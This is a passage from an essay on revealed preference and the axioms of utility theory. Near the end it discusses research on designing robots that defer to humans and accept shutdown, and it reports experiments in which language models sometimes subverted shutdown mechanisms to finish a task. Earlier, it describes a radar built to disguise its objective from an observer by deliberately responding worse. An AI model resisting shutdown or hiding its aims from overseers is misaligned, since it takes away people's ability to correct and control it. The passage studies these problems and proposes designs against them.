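Suppose that on a third trip apples cost 1, buns cost 4 and the shopper has 8 to spend. A shopper who maximises $ab$ again spends half the money on each good and buys four apples and one bun. For a shopper who maximises $\min(a+2b, 2a+b)$, the first term is $8 - 2b$ for any basket that uses up the money, so every bun lowers it and the shopper buys eight apples and no buns. The product function gives that basket a value of zero, the same as an empty one. Both functions fit everything the shopper has done so far, but they describe people who want different things.

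The record doesn't even show which of its two bundles the shopper likes better. The two functions above rate them equally. But if we raise the utility of one apple and two buns to 5 and leave the other numbers alone, the inequalities still hold, and the recipe gives $\min(a+2b, 2a+b+1)$. This function also rationalises both purchases, but it ranks one apple and two buns higher. By symmetry, another function ranks the other bundle higher. Krishnamurthy recommends estimating the whole set of functions that fit. Some of these functions differ in how they rank the bundles, not only in the numbers they assign.

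Some features of a ranking can't be detected from any finite list of purchases. For example, no such list can show that a shopper dislikes mixtures. If any function of the required kind fits the list, Afriat's method produces a concave one that also fits, and a concave function never ranks a mixture of two equally good baskets below either of them.

Passing the test may also mean very little. Suppose a machine has 4 to spend on each of the first two trips and picks its baskets at random along the budget line, with fractions of apples and buns allowed. It fails only if the first basket would have cost less than 4 on the second trip and the second basket would have cost less than 4 on the first. Each happens a third of the time, so the machine passes in eight cases out of nine. The test gets harder to pass as there are more trips and the budget lines cross more often, but passing on a short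 record is poor evidence that the buyer was pursuing anything.

### Two diners in one restaurant

Everything so far has assumed that the shopper knows the prices. A shopper who maximises $ab$ and means to spend 4 might read the two price labels the wrong way round. On the first trip this shopper thinks that apples cost 2 and buns 1, picks up one apple and two buns, and pays 5. On the second trip the shopper misreads the labels again, takes two apples and a bun, and again pays 5. This is exactly the record of the inconsistent shopper, even though this shopper's preferences are consistent, so Afriat's test is a joint test of preferences and beliefs.

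In Guala's best example, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli tonight. Vincent prefers it to its rival, Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but believes it is closed. An observer who records only where they ate would wrongly attribute the same preference to both.

We could tell them apart if we knew what they believed. But to infer from Tony's choice that he thinks Vesuvio is closed, we would first need to know that he prefers Vesuvio. Inferring an agent's preferences from choices requires already knowing the agent's beliefs, and vice versa. Guala calls this a circle with no satisfactory way out for a theorist who wants to use only behaviour.

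The circle matters for prediction. In another of Guala's cases, Tony gives nothing towards a Christmas fair because he expects nobody else to give, though he would be sorry if it didn't happen. Vincent gives nothing because he hates Christmas fairs. If the neighbours begin to contribute, Tony may well join them, but Vincent won't.

More observations help, but only partly. If Tony eats at Vesuvio on most other nights, we would guess that something unusual kept him away tonight. That guess assumes that his tastes are stable and that he generally knows which restaurants are open. Bets on whether Vesuvio is open would tell us more. But as with the household's contract for December coal, we could infer Tony's beliefs from them only by assuming something about what he wants, such as that £10 is worth the same to him whether or not Vesuvio is open. A theorist can start by assuming something about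 what Tony wants or what he knows, but can't derive that assumption from his choices alone.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that choices are evidence about preferences. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two claims that the phrase "revealed preference" tends to conflate: that economists should use only choices as evidence, and that economic theories are only about choices. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, much as an archaeologist may have only pots as evidence but is studying the people who used them. The second claim is about what a preference is, a question with three main answers: a pattern in choices, a mental state, or a disposition that various mechanisms can produce.

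### Preferences as patterns of choice

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2008 essay "The Case for Mindless Economics" is an uncompromising defence of the behavioural reading. As Dietrich and List summarise them, they held that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice have the same content. They also wanted economists to represent choices as the maximisation of some function. "Standard economics does not address mental processes," they wrote (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, saying that a shopper prefers tea to coffee summarises the shopper's choices without explaining them.

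Revealed preference is attractive because it assumes little about the mind. An economist who wants to know what a tax will do to beer sales has figures for what households bought but can't observe what they were thinking. If a preference simply is a pattern in those purchases, the economist can attribute one without inferring anything further. The theory also doesn't have to change when psychologists change their minds about how people decide, which was Robbins's reason too for staying out of psychology.

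Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that this reading survives the belief problem. She accepts that economists must take account of beliefs, and proposes that they do so when they describe the agent's options. As far as Tony knew, his options were Bella Napoli and a locked door at Vesuvio, while Vincent's were two open restaurants. Under these descriptions the two choices differ, and we can still treat preference as nothing more than choice from a menu. Thoma calls the concession a limited mentalism, since it brings in agents' beliefs but not their motivations.

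Guala had considered a similar reply, and called it good science but a defeat for behaviourism, which aimed to avoid unobservable mental states. This worries Thoma less because she wants only to keep preferences behavioural, and doesn't share the wider aim of removing everything mental from economics.

Beck raises a deeper objection to Thoma's proposal. As he reports it, a description of the options should fit the agent's beliefs and include a perceived feature whenever its presence or absence would change what the agent chooses. In her example, Sam swallows a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. The description has to mention that Sam expected avocado but can leave out the colour of the spoon, presumably because Sam cares about the taste and not about the spoon. If so, the economist has used information about Sam's preferences to describe the options, without calling it that.

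Thoma could answer that the economist needs to know only that the expected taste affects Sam's choices, not why. This works for features that the economist has already seen affect those choices. But when a new feature appears, such as an organic label on the avocado, no past choice shows whether it belongs in the description. The economist has to guess, and the obvious basis for a guess is some idea of what Sam wants from food.

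Another complaint is that patterns of choice can't explain choices. If Tony's preference for Vesuvio is just his habit of going there, then saying he goes because he prefers it just means he goes because he goes. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this complaint relies on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists ought to reject. She offers them a unificationist view instead. Roughly, we explain a fact by fitting it into a pattern that covers many others. The formula $ab$ would then help explain the shopper's first purchase because it also covers the second and any number of later ones.

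This is a reasonable account of what economists often do, but it needs more than a record of purchases. The functions $ab$ and $\min(a+2b, 2a+b)$ unify the first two trips equally well. If only one of them is right, it must be because of what the shopper would buy on a third trip, which may never take place. Behaviourists' best option seems to be to count the choices an agent would make along with those it has made, but this goes some way beyond Samuelson's list of purchases. Nobody can observe what a shopper would have bought at other prices, and any fact about this presumably depends on something about the shopper.

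### Preferences as mental states

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines preferences in economics as total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank one thing against another, subjective because they belong to a particular agent, and total because they take into account everything the agent considers relevant to the choice. Robbins's loyal customer, who pays extra to keep the baker happy, therefore prefers the more expensive loaf. Loyalty is part of the basis for that preference, rather than a reason to act against a preference for the cheaper loaf.

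This reading easily explains the case of the two diners. Tony still prefers Vesuvio while he eats at Bella Napoli, because a preference leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs. The reading also allows for preferences between things that nobody can choose. A person may prefer winning a car in a raffle to winning a holiday, although nobody can pick the winning ticket. If we ask the person about the raffle, it is more natural to treat the answer as a report of a preference they already have, although a behaviourist can treat it as one more piece of behaviour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

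Dietrich and List give a general argument for believing in such states. Physicists accepted, at least provisionally, that there were Higgs bosons before anyone had detected one, because their best theory required them. Economic theories of choice likewise require states that play the roles of preferences and beliefs. If economics is a normal science, economists should treat these states as real too, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. Dietrich and List add that playing these roles makes a state mental, or is at least a good sign that it is. Functionalism is the view that a state counts as mental because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of.

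If Gul and Pesendorfer are right that only choices matter, an economist has no reason to ask Tony why he went to Bella Napoli. Dietrich and List think the economist should ask, because sciences keep acquiring new kinds of evidence and economists need not be limited to the kind their predecessors used. Tony might lie or deceive himself, but as long as his answer is better than a guess, it helps with the problem that his choice leaves open.

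Dietrich and List's argument relies on theories that we have independent reasons to doubt. People don't compare every pair of options, and they sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Dietrich and List reply that theories simplify, and that a simplified model of a volcano is still a model of a real volcano. But we have observed volcanoes, and nobody has observed a complete ranking of everything a person might choose. Like the everyday experience that Robbins appealed to, the argument therefore supports the existence of preferences better than it supports the existence of a preference ordering.

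Thoma raises a related worry in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. According to Beck, she argues that the theory requires preferences between options described in minute detail, such as tea on the morning of an important meeting, and that people rarely form attitudes to anything so specific before they act. They want something that tastes good, or they want to stay calm, and choose accordingly. Beck answers that a functionalist need not look for a conscious attitude. Whatever leads someone to choose coffee on ordinary mornings and tea before meetings can count as the preference, even if the person has never considered the general rule. This seems right, but it makes the mental reading more plausible by making it less like the everyday idea of judging one thing better than another.

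Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, doubts that economists need Hausman's definition, or any explicit definition of the kind he wanted. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks the right reading of utilities and degrees of belief depends on what the theory is used for. He prefers to treat them as psychologically real when the aim is to describe how people behave. But he argues that we need the behaviouristic reading, on which they merely represent the agent's preferences, to tell people how they ought to choose.

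### Preferences as dispositions

Guala rejects both readings. He holds that a preference is a disposition to choose certain things given certain beliefs. Solubility and fragility are also dispositions. Cooks knew that salt dissolves in water long before chemists could explain why, and people can warn others that a vase is fragile without a theory of how glass breaks. In each case something inside the object brings about the result, but calling the object soluble or fragile doesn't specify what.

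Leaving the cause of a choice open is useful because the cause may vary. Suppose Tony once fell ill after eating a pepperoni pizza and has turned down three since. The first time, his stomach turned at the sight of it. The second time, he remembered being ill and decided against it. By the third time, he refused out of habit, without thinking. Guala considers it correct to say that Tony had the same preference throughout, although a different process produced each refusal.

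His most instructive example concerns preferences that run in a circle. Somebody is choosing between three cars, X, Y and Z, and ranks them by comfort, speed and price:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

Weighing the three attributes against each other is hard, so the buyer compares the cars in pairs and picks whichever wins on more attributes. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price, so the buyer's choices form a cycle.

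The same circle can arise when a three-member hiring committee chooses among three candidates for a university post, Smith, Jones and Brown. If each member ranks the candidates the way the cars ranked on one of the three attributes, and the university's rules require the committee to compare candidates in pairs and decide by majority vote, the committee prefers Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown, and Brown to Smith. The buyer's circle comes from a mental short cut, but the committee's comes from the voting rule and would appear even if every member had weighed the candidates with great care. Presenting the cars in another way might therefore help the buyer, whereas the university would have to change its rules.

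A disposition may not be enough for a preference, since salt is disposed to dissolve and nobody thinks it prefers to. Guala looks for behaviour that changes systematically as incentives change. Laboratory mice that have to work for different kinds of water produce a well-defined demand curve, and hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. A drug habit that no increase in price could affect would fall outside the theory, though he adds that even addicts usually respond to price to some extent.

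Another objection is that citing a disposition explains nothing, as when Molière's doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to make them sleep. Guala concedes that a disposition doesn't help someone who wants to know how the thing works. But the difficulty also affects prediction. Suppose Tony learns that a virus, not the pizza, had made him ill. He will probably start eating pepperoni again if his refusals come from deliberation, but he may not if they come from habit or nausea. The three processes produce the same behaviour only until something changes that affects one of them and not the others. We therefore need to know something about what produces a preference to know how far we can rely on it. Guala partly accepts this, since he thinks that economists usually model a disposition better once they understand its causes.

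This view is close to functionalism, which also allows one role to have many possible occupants, and Guala admits that functionalists would accept his main premise. He resists the word "mental" because, for most economists, it means whatever the psychology of human decisions studies, and no single science seems likely to explain the preferences of people, crabs and committees. That is a good reason for economists to avoid the word, but Guala and the functionalists still largely agree about what is going on inside Tony.

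### Firms, committees and machines

On the behavioural reading, who or what is choosing does not matter. A firm whose purchases satisfy GARP has a preference ordering in the same sense as a person. The hiring committee's preferences form a cycle, so it has no ordering. The two drinks machines have the same preferences because they always make the same choices, even though one calculates utilities and the other consults an enormous table.

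People who take preferences to be mental states disagree about what can have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes mentalists who attribute preferences to humans, and perhaps to higher animals, but not to machines, plants or institutions. On their view, a machine may choose as if it had preferences without having any. Functionalists attribute preferences more widely, because they count a state as a preference if it plays the role of one. Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that organised groups can have beliefs and aims of their own, and by the same reasoning a machine would have a preference if some state inside it played that role. The stored utilities in the first drinks machine are good candidates because each one influences so many of its choices. It is harder to find such a state in the machine that uses a table.

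Guala attributes preferences to all of these, and leaves the explanation to whichever science suits the case: "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". His account works especially well for groups, whose preferences need not match those of any member. In one example, Vincent prefers the mountains and his wife Margie the sea, so the family spends half of every holiday in each. The household treats sea and mountains as perfect complements, like left and right shoes, although neither spouse wants that combination. An economist could predict their bookings from the household's preferences. But if Margie stopped coming, half the bookings might suddenly disappear without anybody's tastes having changed, and only someone who knew the family's rule would expect this. A firm's purchases can change just as unexpectedly when its board rewrites its purchasing policy.

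Engineers already run Samuelson's kind of test on machines. Krishnamurthy applies Afriat's theorem to radars that adjust their signals to whatever they are tracking. A drone varies its manoeuvres, which serve as prices, and an observer records the radar's responses, which serve as purchases. If the record satisfies GARP, the observer can treat the radar as maximising a utility function without taking a view on whether it has a mind. The observer can then estimate the set of utility functions that fit the record and try to predict the radar's next response.

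Krishnamurthy also discusses how to design a radar that hides its utility function from such an observer. Suppose its designers make it occasionally give a slightly worse response than it could, so that its record fails the test. If a preference is only a pattern in the recorded responses, this radar has no preference ordering to hide. But its designers would say that they gave it an objective and then added a routine to disguise it. A behaviourist could appeal to how the radar would respond with the routine switched off, but knowing that the routine exists, or what switching it off would involve, requires knowing something about how the radar works.

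## What the axioms stop an agent from wanting

Several axioms of utility theory exclude agents whose aims are clear and stable. Theorists often present the axioms as rules of consistency, which let an agent want anything as long as its preferences are consistent with each other. The best examples of excluded agents violate one axiom and satisfy the others, so general confusion can't explain the violation.

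### Completeness and the small raise

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and to whom neither career seems better. If this person can compare every pair of options, as completeness requires, the two careers must tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* tests for a tie by improving the legal career slightly and seeing whether it now beats the musical one, as it would if the two had been tied. But even if the legal career came with a slightly higher salary, the person may well still find neither better, in which case the careers were not tied.

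A person may strictly prefer neither a legal career ($l$) nor a career as a clarinetist ($c$) to the other. Completeness then implies that $l \sim c$. The person also prefers the legal career with a raise ($l^+$) to the same career without one, so transitivity implies that $l^+ \succ c$. But the person may deny preferring $l^+$ to $c$. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

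Chang gives a case in which ignorance is harder to believe than in the career choice, where one career might be better for the person without their knowing which. Someone tastes a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea, and likes neither better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. This drinker notices the improvement, unlike the one who cannot taste a single grain of sugar, so it is hard to see what else they could be missing about their own taste.

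Chang also gives a version that doesn't depend on a verdict about any particular pair. Suppose a legal career is worse than the musical one at a low enough salary and better at a high enough one. If a single dollar can't turn a worse career into a better one, there must be salaries in between at which neither career is better. But the careers can't be equally good at those salaries. If they were, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar could turn a worse career into a better one.

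This argument resembles the old proof that a man with a full head of hair is bald, because removing one hair never makes anyone bald. Chang denies that it is the same kind of argument, but John Broome and others think that vagueness explains these cases. On their view, either one career is better or the two tie, but it is indeterminate which. That would save completeness in principle, but it wouldn't help a theorist write down the person's ranking, because no fact about the person would determine which of many rankings was right.

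The example also doesn't show which axiom to give up. According to *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, somebody who assumes completeness can use the same argument against transitivity. Music would then tie with the legal career both before and after the raise, even though the raise makes the legal career better. Which axiom fails matters for a theory of rationality, but either way the person has no preference ordering.

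A more promising defence of completeness separates the agent's preferences from the value of the options. Chang thinks some options are "on a par", meaning that we can compare them even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. Wlodek Rabinowicz interprets this to mean that an agent may rationally prefer either one. If so, every agent could have a complete ranking, even though nothing about the options determines it. But completeness requires the agent to form a preference, which Rabinowicz's account only permits.

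Another defence is that the person will have to choose something, and that the choice will reveal a preference. This is natural for a behaviourist, but one choice is weak evidence of a preference. The same person might take the law over music one day and music over the better-paid law the next. Since they would always take the raise if the only alternative was the same job without it, their choices would form a cycle. (Whether anybody could exploit them depends on how they plan their choices.)

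### Utility without completeness

Robert Aumann found completeness hard to accept, even as an ideal. In his example, somebody prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea. They prefer the lottery if the chances are reversed, but are unwilling to say exactly where the break-even point lies.

Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) showed that much of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory still holds for a person whose preferences are incomplete. There is still a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to any lottery the person prefers, but a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. Two years later, Aumann reported that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated and needed a stronger version of an assumption related to continuity.

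Suppose a person values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and will say only that cocoa lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. They have no preference between cocoa and an even chance of tea or coffee. Raising the chance of tea to 51 per cent improves the lottery but doesn't make it better than cocoa, just as a raise doesn't make a career in law better than one in music. A single function that put cocoa at 0.5 would respect all the preferences this person has, but it would also rank the 51 per cent lottery above cocoa, when the person has no preference between them.

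Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2002), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, avoid this by using a whole set $U$ of utility functions. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another when every function in the set agrees:

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_x L(x)\,u(x) \geq \sum_x M(x)\,u(x) \quad \text{for every } u \in U.$$

For the cocoa drinker, $U$ contains a function for each value of cocoa from 0.4 to 0.6. Dubra and colleagues proved, under a technical condition on the set of prizes, that a transitive ranking has a representation of this kind if and only if it satisfies independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. One function is enough exactly when the ranking is also complete.

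Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that people may not always be able to say which of two options they prefer. They expected a theory for such people to need "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They thought such a theory would be more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not develop it.

The set of functions can also represent a group's preferences. If the hiring committee with the circular preferences had required unanimity instead of a majority, it would have had no cycle. But its members disagreed about every pair of candidates, so it would have left all the candidates unranked.

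### Continuity and absolute priorities

The continuity axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries, implies that an agent will accept some risk of any outcome, however bad, for any improvement, however slight.

Suppose someone refuses to take any chance of breaking a promise, whatever the gain. Let $M$ be keeping the promise, $L$ keeping it and winning £1,000, and $N$ breaking it. This person prefers $L$ to $M$ and $M$ to $N$, but prefers $M$ to every mixture of $L$ and $N$, so their preferences violate continuity.

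No assignment of real numbers can represent this. Set $u(N) = 0$ and $u(M) = 1$. Since $L$ is better than $M$, its utility must be $1 + g$ for some positive $g$. A gamble with a chance $\varepsilon$ of $N$ and otherwise $L$ has a higher expected utility than $M$ whenever

$$(1-\varepsilon)(1+g) > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \varepsilon < \frac{g}{1+g}.$$

If $g$ is 0.001, the agent will accept any risk below 1 in 1,001. A smaller $g$ reduces the acceptable risk but never brings it to zero. Giving $N$ a utility of minus infinity doesn't solve the problem, because every gamble with any chance of $N$ would then have an expected utility of minus infinity. The agent would be indifferent between a one-in-a-billion risk of breaking the promise and the certainty of breaking it.

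The promise-keeper's preferences are lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance of keeping the promise, and compares the expected utility of the money only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive, and satisfies independence. The agent who ranks mixtures by the amount of tea, and looks at the milk only to break ties, has lexicographic preferences too.

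The main argument for continuity is that absolute priorities require giving up too much. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the example of a robot with an absolute rule against killing. (Non-Archimedean utilities allow some values to be infinitely greater than others.) If asked to drive out for coffee, the robot may refuse, because driving always carries some chance of a fatal accident. Most people who say that no convenience is worth a life still drive to the shops. Almost everything an agent does slightly changes the chance of breaking an important rule, so if its preferences were lexicographic, its second priority would hardly ever affect its choices.

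Softening the rule to ignore very small risks creates other problems. Suppose the promise-keeper ignores any risk below one in a million. They turn down the £1,000 if it carries a risk of 1.5 in a million. But they accept a coin toss that gives them this gamble on heads and the safe option on tails, because the overall risk is 0.75 in a million. Independence requires them to refuse the toss. They might also accept many such tosses, whose risks add up.

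These are good reasons for most agents not to have absolute priorities, but they don't show that the promise-keeper is inconsistent. Continuity excludes the promise-keeper because of what they value, though they may know exactly how much they give up by following the rule and think it worthwhile.

### Independence and the mother's coin

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that independence leaves no room for caring about fair chances. The axiom requires, among other things, that two equally good lotteries remain equally good after we mix each with the same third lottery. In Mark Machina's later version of Diamond's example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright.

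Let $a$ be the outcome in which Abigail gets the treat and $b$ the one in which Benjamin does. Since $a \sim b$, we can mix each with $b$ in equal parts, and independence gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{2}b + \tfrac{1}{2}b = b.$$

So the coin toss should be exactly as good as giving the treat to Benjamin. No choice of utilities can make the toss better than both of its outcomes, because the average of two numbers is never higher than both of them.

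The mother's preferences are still complete, transitive and continuous. If $p$ is Abigail's chance of getting the treat, we could represent them by the formula $p(1-p)$, which is highest at one half and zero when either child is certain to get it. But they can't be represented by averaging the values of the outcomes, because the mother cares about how the chances are divided between the children.

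There is a strong argument that the mother shouldn't prefer tossing a coin to giving Benjamin the treat outright. If the coin lands tails, Benjamin gets the treat, as he would have without a toss. If it lands heads, Abigail gets it, and the mother has no objection to that. So the toss seems to make no difference that she cares about. The mother can answer that she wants both children to have a chance, and that we can't see this by looking at heads and tails separately.

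Machina considered a further difficulty, which arises once the coin lands heads and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. If only future chances matter, she should agree, and keep agreeing every time somebody wins. But she can sensibly reply that Benjamin has had his chance, which makes her preferences depend on past chances as well as future ones.

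Defenders of independence can also redescribe the outcomes, so that getting the treat in a fair draw counts as a different outcome from getting it as the favourite. Without a change like this, the axiom requires the mother to care only about who gets the treat.

### Savage and the rainy day

Savage's theory also assumes that an outcome has the same value in every state of the world. Part of this is a condition on preferences. Write $x_E z$ for the act that gives $x$ if the event $E$ happens and $z$ otherwise. For any event that the agent doesn't regard as practically impossible, Savage required that

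$$x \succ y \iff x_E z \succ y_E z.$$

Somebody who generally prefers ice cream to soup, but prefers soup in cold weather, violates this condition. Wanting soup when it is cold is not incoherent. Savage's defenders would say that "soup" is too vague a description of the outcome.

A change in how much something matters is harder to deal with. Suppose an ice-cream seller needs money more when it rains, because few people buy ice cream then. The seller thinks there is a 1/3 chance of rain, and £10 has a utility of 2 to them on a wet day and 1 on a dry day. The expected utility of a bet that pays £10 if it rains is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = \tfrac{2}{3}$, and that of a bet that pays £10 if it stays dry is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{2}{3}$. The seller is therefore indifferent between the bets.

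An observer who assumes that £10 is worth the same to the seller whether or not it rains will infer that the seller thinks rain is as likely as not. More bets of this kind won't expose the mistake, because the observer's description of the seller predicts the same choices as the correct one. Savage's method of inferring beliefs from bets relies on this assumption about what the agent wants.

Benavoli and colleagues drop Savage's assumption when they model a machine that learns from a person's choices. Their machine learns a value for each act as a whole, without splitting it into probabilities and utilities of outcomes. If the person's choices fit the assumption, the machine can still split the value afterwards.

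### Wanting enough

The theory of consumer choice often assumes non-satiation, which means that people always want more of something. The weakest common version is local non-satiation: for every bundle $x$ and every distance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a bundle $y$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ such that $y \succ x$. However good a bundle is, some small change would improve it. The form of Afriat's theorem given earlier makes the stronger assumption that more of any good is an improvement.

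Suppose somebody wants exactly two cups of tea a day and nothing else. We can represent their preferences by $-(t-2)^2$, where $t$ is the number of cups. The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, but two cups is the best possible bundle. With enough money for five cups, this person buys two and leaves the rest of the money unspent. A machine that keeps a tank of water at 40 degrees has the same kind of aim.

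Economists need non-satiation to infer strict preferences from purchases. Suppose a shopper spends 4 on $x$ when $y$ would have cost 3. Under non-satiation, some basket close to $y$ was better than $y$ and cost no more than 4, but the shopper chose $x$, so they must strictly prefer $x$ to $y$. If the shopper might have been satisfied with $y$, we can infer only that they like $x$ at least as much.

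The axioms of expected utility don't imply non-satiation, the assumption that an agent always wants more. This assumption is usually safe for shoppers, since most people want more than they can afford. But when Dubra and colleagues consider lotteries over money, they have to add the condition that the agent prefers more money to less.

### Machines designed to violate the axioms

Benavoli and colleagues argue that designers of artificial agents should want their agents to have some of the preferences that the standard axioms exclude. They begin with an "assistance game", in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility but must learn it from the human's choices. The robot has thought of an alternative to the status quo and can carry it out, do nothing, or let the human decide.

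Suppose the status quo is worth 0 and the robot thinks the alternative is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Choosing the alternative at once has an expected value of 2. If the robot defers to a human who never makes mistakes, the human accepts the alternative only when it is worth 10, so the expected value is 5. Even if the human chooses wrongly one time in ten, deferring is worth 4.2. But if the robot is certain the alternative is worth 10, choosing it at once is worth 10, while deferring to the fallible human is worth only 9.

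Benavoli and colleagues' first proposition generalises this. If the human makes no mistakes, the robot never does worse by deferring. If the human is fallible and the robot has no uncertainty about the human's utility, deferring is never optimal. If the human is fallible and the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on how fallible and how uncertain they are. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred.

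Benavoli and colleagues then drop completeness. Suppose the human judges options by two utility functions that sometimes conflict. If forced to choose, the human may weigh the two functions differently on different occasions and so reverse an earlier choice. A robot that assumes a single utility function will treat these reversals as mistakes. If it also has no uncertainty, it will never defer to the human, even though the human is perfectly rational. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually train language models on such forced choices, asking people which of two answers is better without letting them say that they can't compare the two.

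The proposed remedy is to let the human report that options are incomparable, and to let the robot keep several utilities for each act. According to the relevant proposition, deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, meaning that no other action is clearly better. The robot still might not defer, since acting at once may be undominated too. Incompleteness also isn't necessary for the robot to defer. According to the paper's first proposition, a robot that assumes a single utility function may still defer to a human who seems to make mistakes, as long as the robot is uncertain enough.

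The case against continuity comes from the problem of shutting a machine down. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They want a robot that meets three desiderata:

- D1: when the human orders a shutdown, the robot never tries to block it.
- D2: when the human hasn't ordered a shutdown, the robot never tries to cause one.
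- D3: the robot's preferences about its tasks don't depend on its preferences about shutdown, or the other way round.

If D3 holds, a standard theorem lets us write the robot's utility as the sum of two terms, one for whether it shuts down and one for how well the task goes. Suppose the task term ranges from 0 to 10. To satisfy D1, shutting down must be worth over 10 more than staying on, or the robot might stay on to complete a valuable task. To satisfy D2, staying on must be worth over 10 more than shutting down. No fixed values for shutting down and staying on can meet both requirements. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot satisfying D3 can satisfy D1 and D2 for all tasks if and only if the value of shutting down depends on what the human has ordered.

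One way to make a robot obey a human is to give it a bonus of 11 for doing so. But if the robot has two tasks, each worth up to 10, it can gain 20 by ignoring the human's order. A larger bonus has the same problem if there is no limit on the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because adding infinity to a good result and to a bad one gives the same total.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility instead. The robot first compares options by whether they comply with the human's instruction, and uses the value of its tasks only to break ties. They prove that this gives the same ranking as a large enough bonus for compliance when the set of tasks is fixed, and it also works for any number of tasks.

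This equivalence weakens the title's claim that AI safety "requires" such utilities. If designers can limit the total value of the robot's tasks, a large enough finite bonus for obeying is sufficient, and the robot needn't violate continuity. Lexicographic utilities are necessary only if there is no such limit, or if the robot must refuse even the smallest risk of disobeying.

In the latter case the robot faces the same difficulty as the one that won't drive. Benavoli and colleagues think that shutdown is easier to handle than a rule against killing, because the instruction is clear and other safeguards can deal with the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But a robot might be slightly less likely to receive an order in the kitchen than in the hall. If it puts the chance of complying above everything else, it will stay in the hall no matter how much anyone wants coffee.

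## What counts as the same option

Redescribing the options can remove an apparent violation of an axiom, as it does for the mother with the coin and the diner who wants soup only in cold weather. But if a theorist may always draw finer distinctions between options, it is unclear what could count as a violation.

### The polite guest

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one the guest leaves. Given a big apple and an orange, the guest takes the big apple. Given an orange and a small apple, the guest takes the orange. Given the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one. These choices form a cycle:

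$$\text{big apple} \succ \text{orange} \succ \text{small apple} \succ \text{big apple}.$$

The cycle appears because the options list only the guest's fruit and leave out what the host gets, not because the guest is confused. Taking the big apple is rude if it leaves the host with a small one, but not if it leaves the host with an orange. If we count these as two options, the guest's ranking no longer has a cycle, because taking the big apple politely comes first and taking it rudely comes last.

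Sen (1993) argued from such cases, in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Economists apply tests like the weak axiom of revealed preference to a list of choices without asking what the person was trying to do, and Sen called this idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". Two statements can contradict each other whatever the speaker's purpose, but taking an apple on one occasion doesn't contradict leaving it on another.

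Sen's best-known example concerns the last apple in a fruit basket. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, state it using a choice function $C$, which gives the options a person chooses from each menu. Let $x$ be taking nothing, and let $y$ and $z$ be two apples. A well-mannered guest leaves the last apple but is happy to take one of two:

$$C(\{x, y\}) = \{x\}, \qquad C(\{x, y, z\}) = \{y\}.$$

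The guest chose $x$ when $y$ was available and $y$ when $x$ was available, which violates the weak axiom.

A menu can also change a choice by giving the chooser information. In another of Sen's examples, somebody accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The second offer has taught them something about the house, so having tea there is no longer the same option. As with Tony and the restaurant he believed was closed, we can make sense of the choice only if we know what the person believes.

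The shopper who bought the more expensive bundle on both trips raises the same doubt. This shopper failed Afriat's test, but if they wanted people to see them spending money, both purchases were what they wanted. The test treats the purchases as contradictory only because it assumes an apple is the same good at any price.

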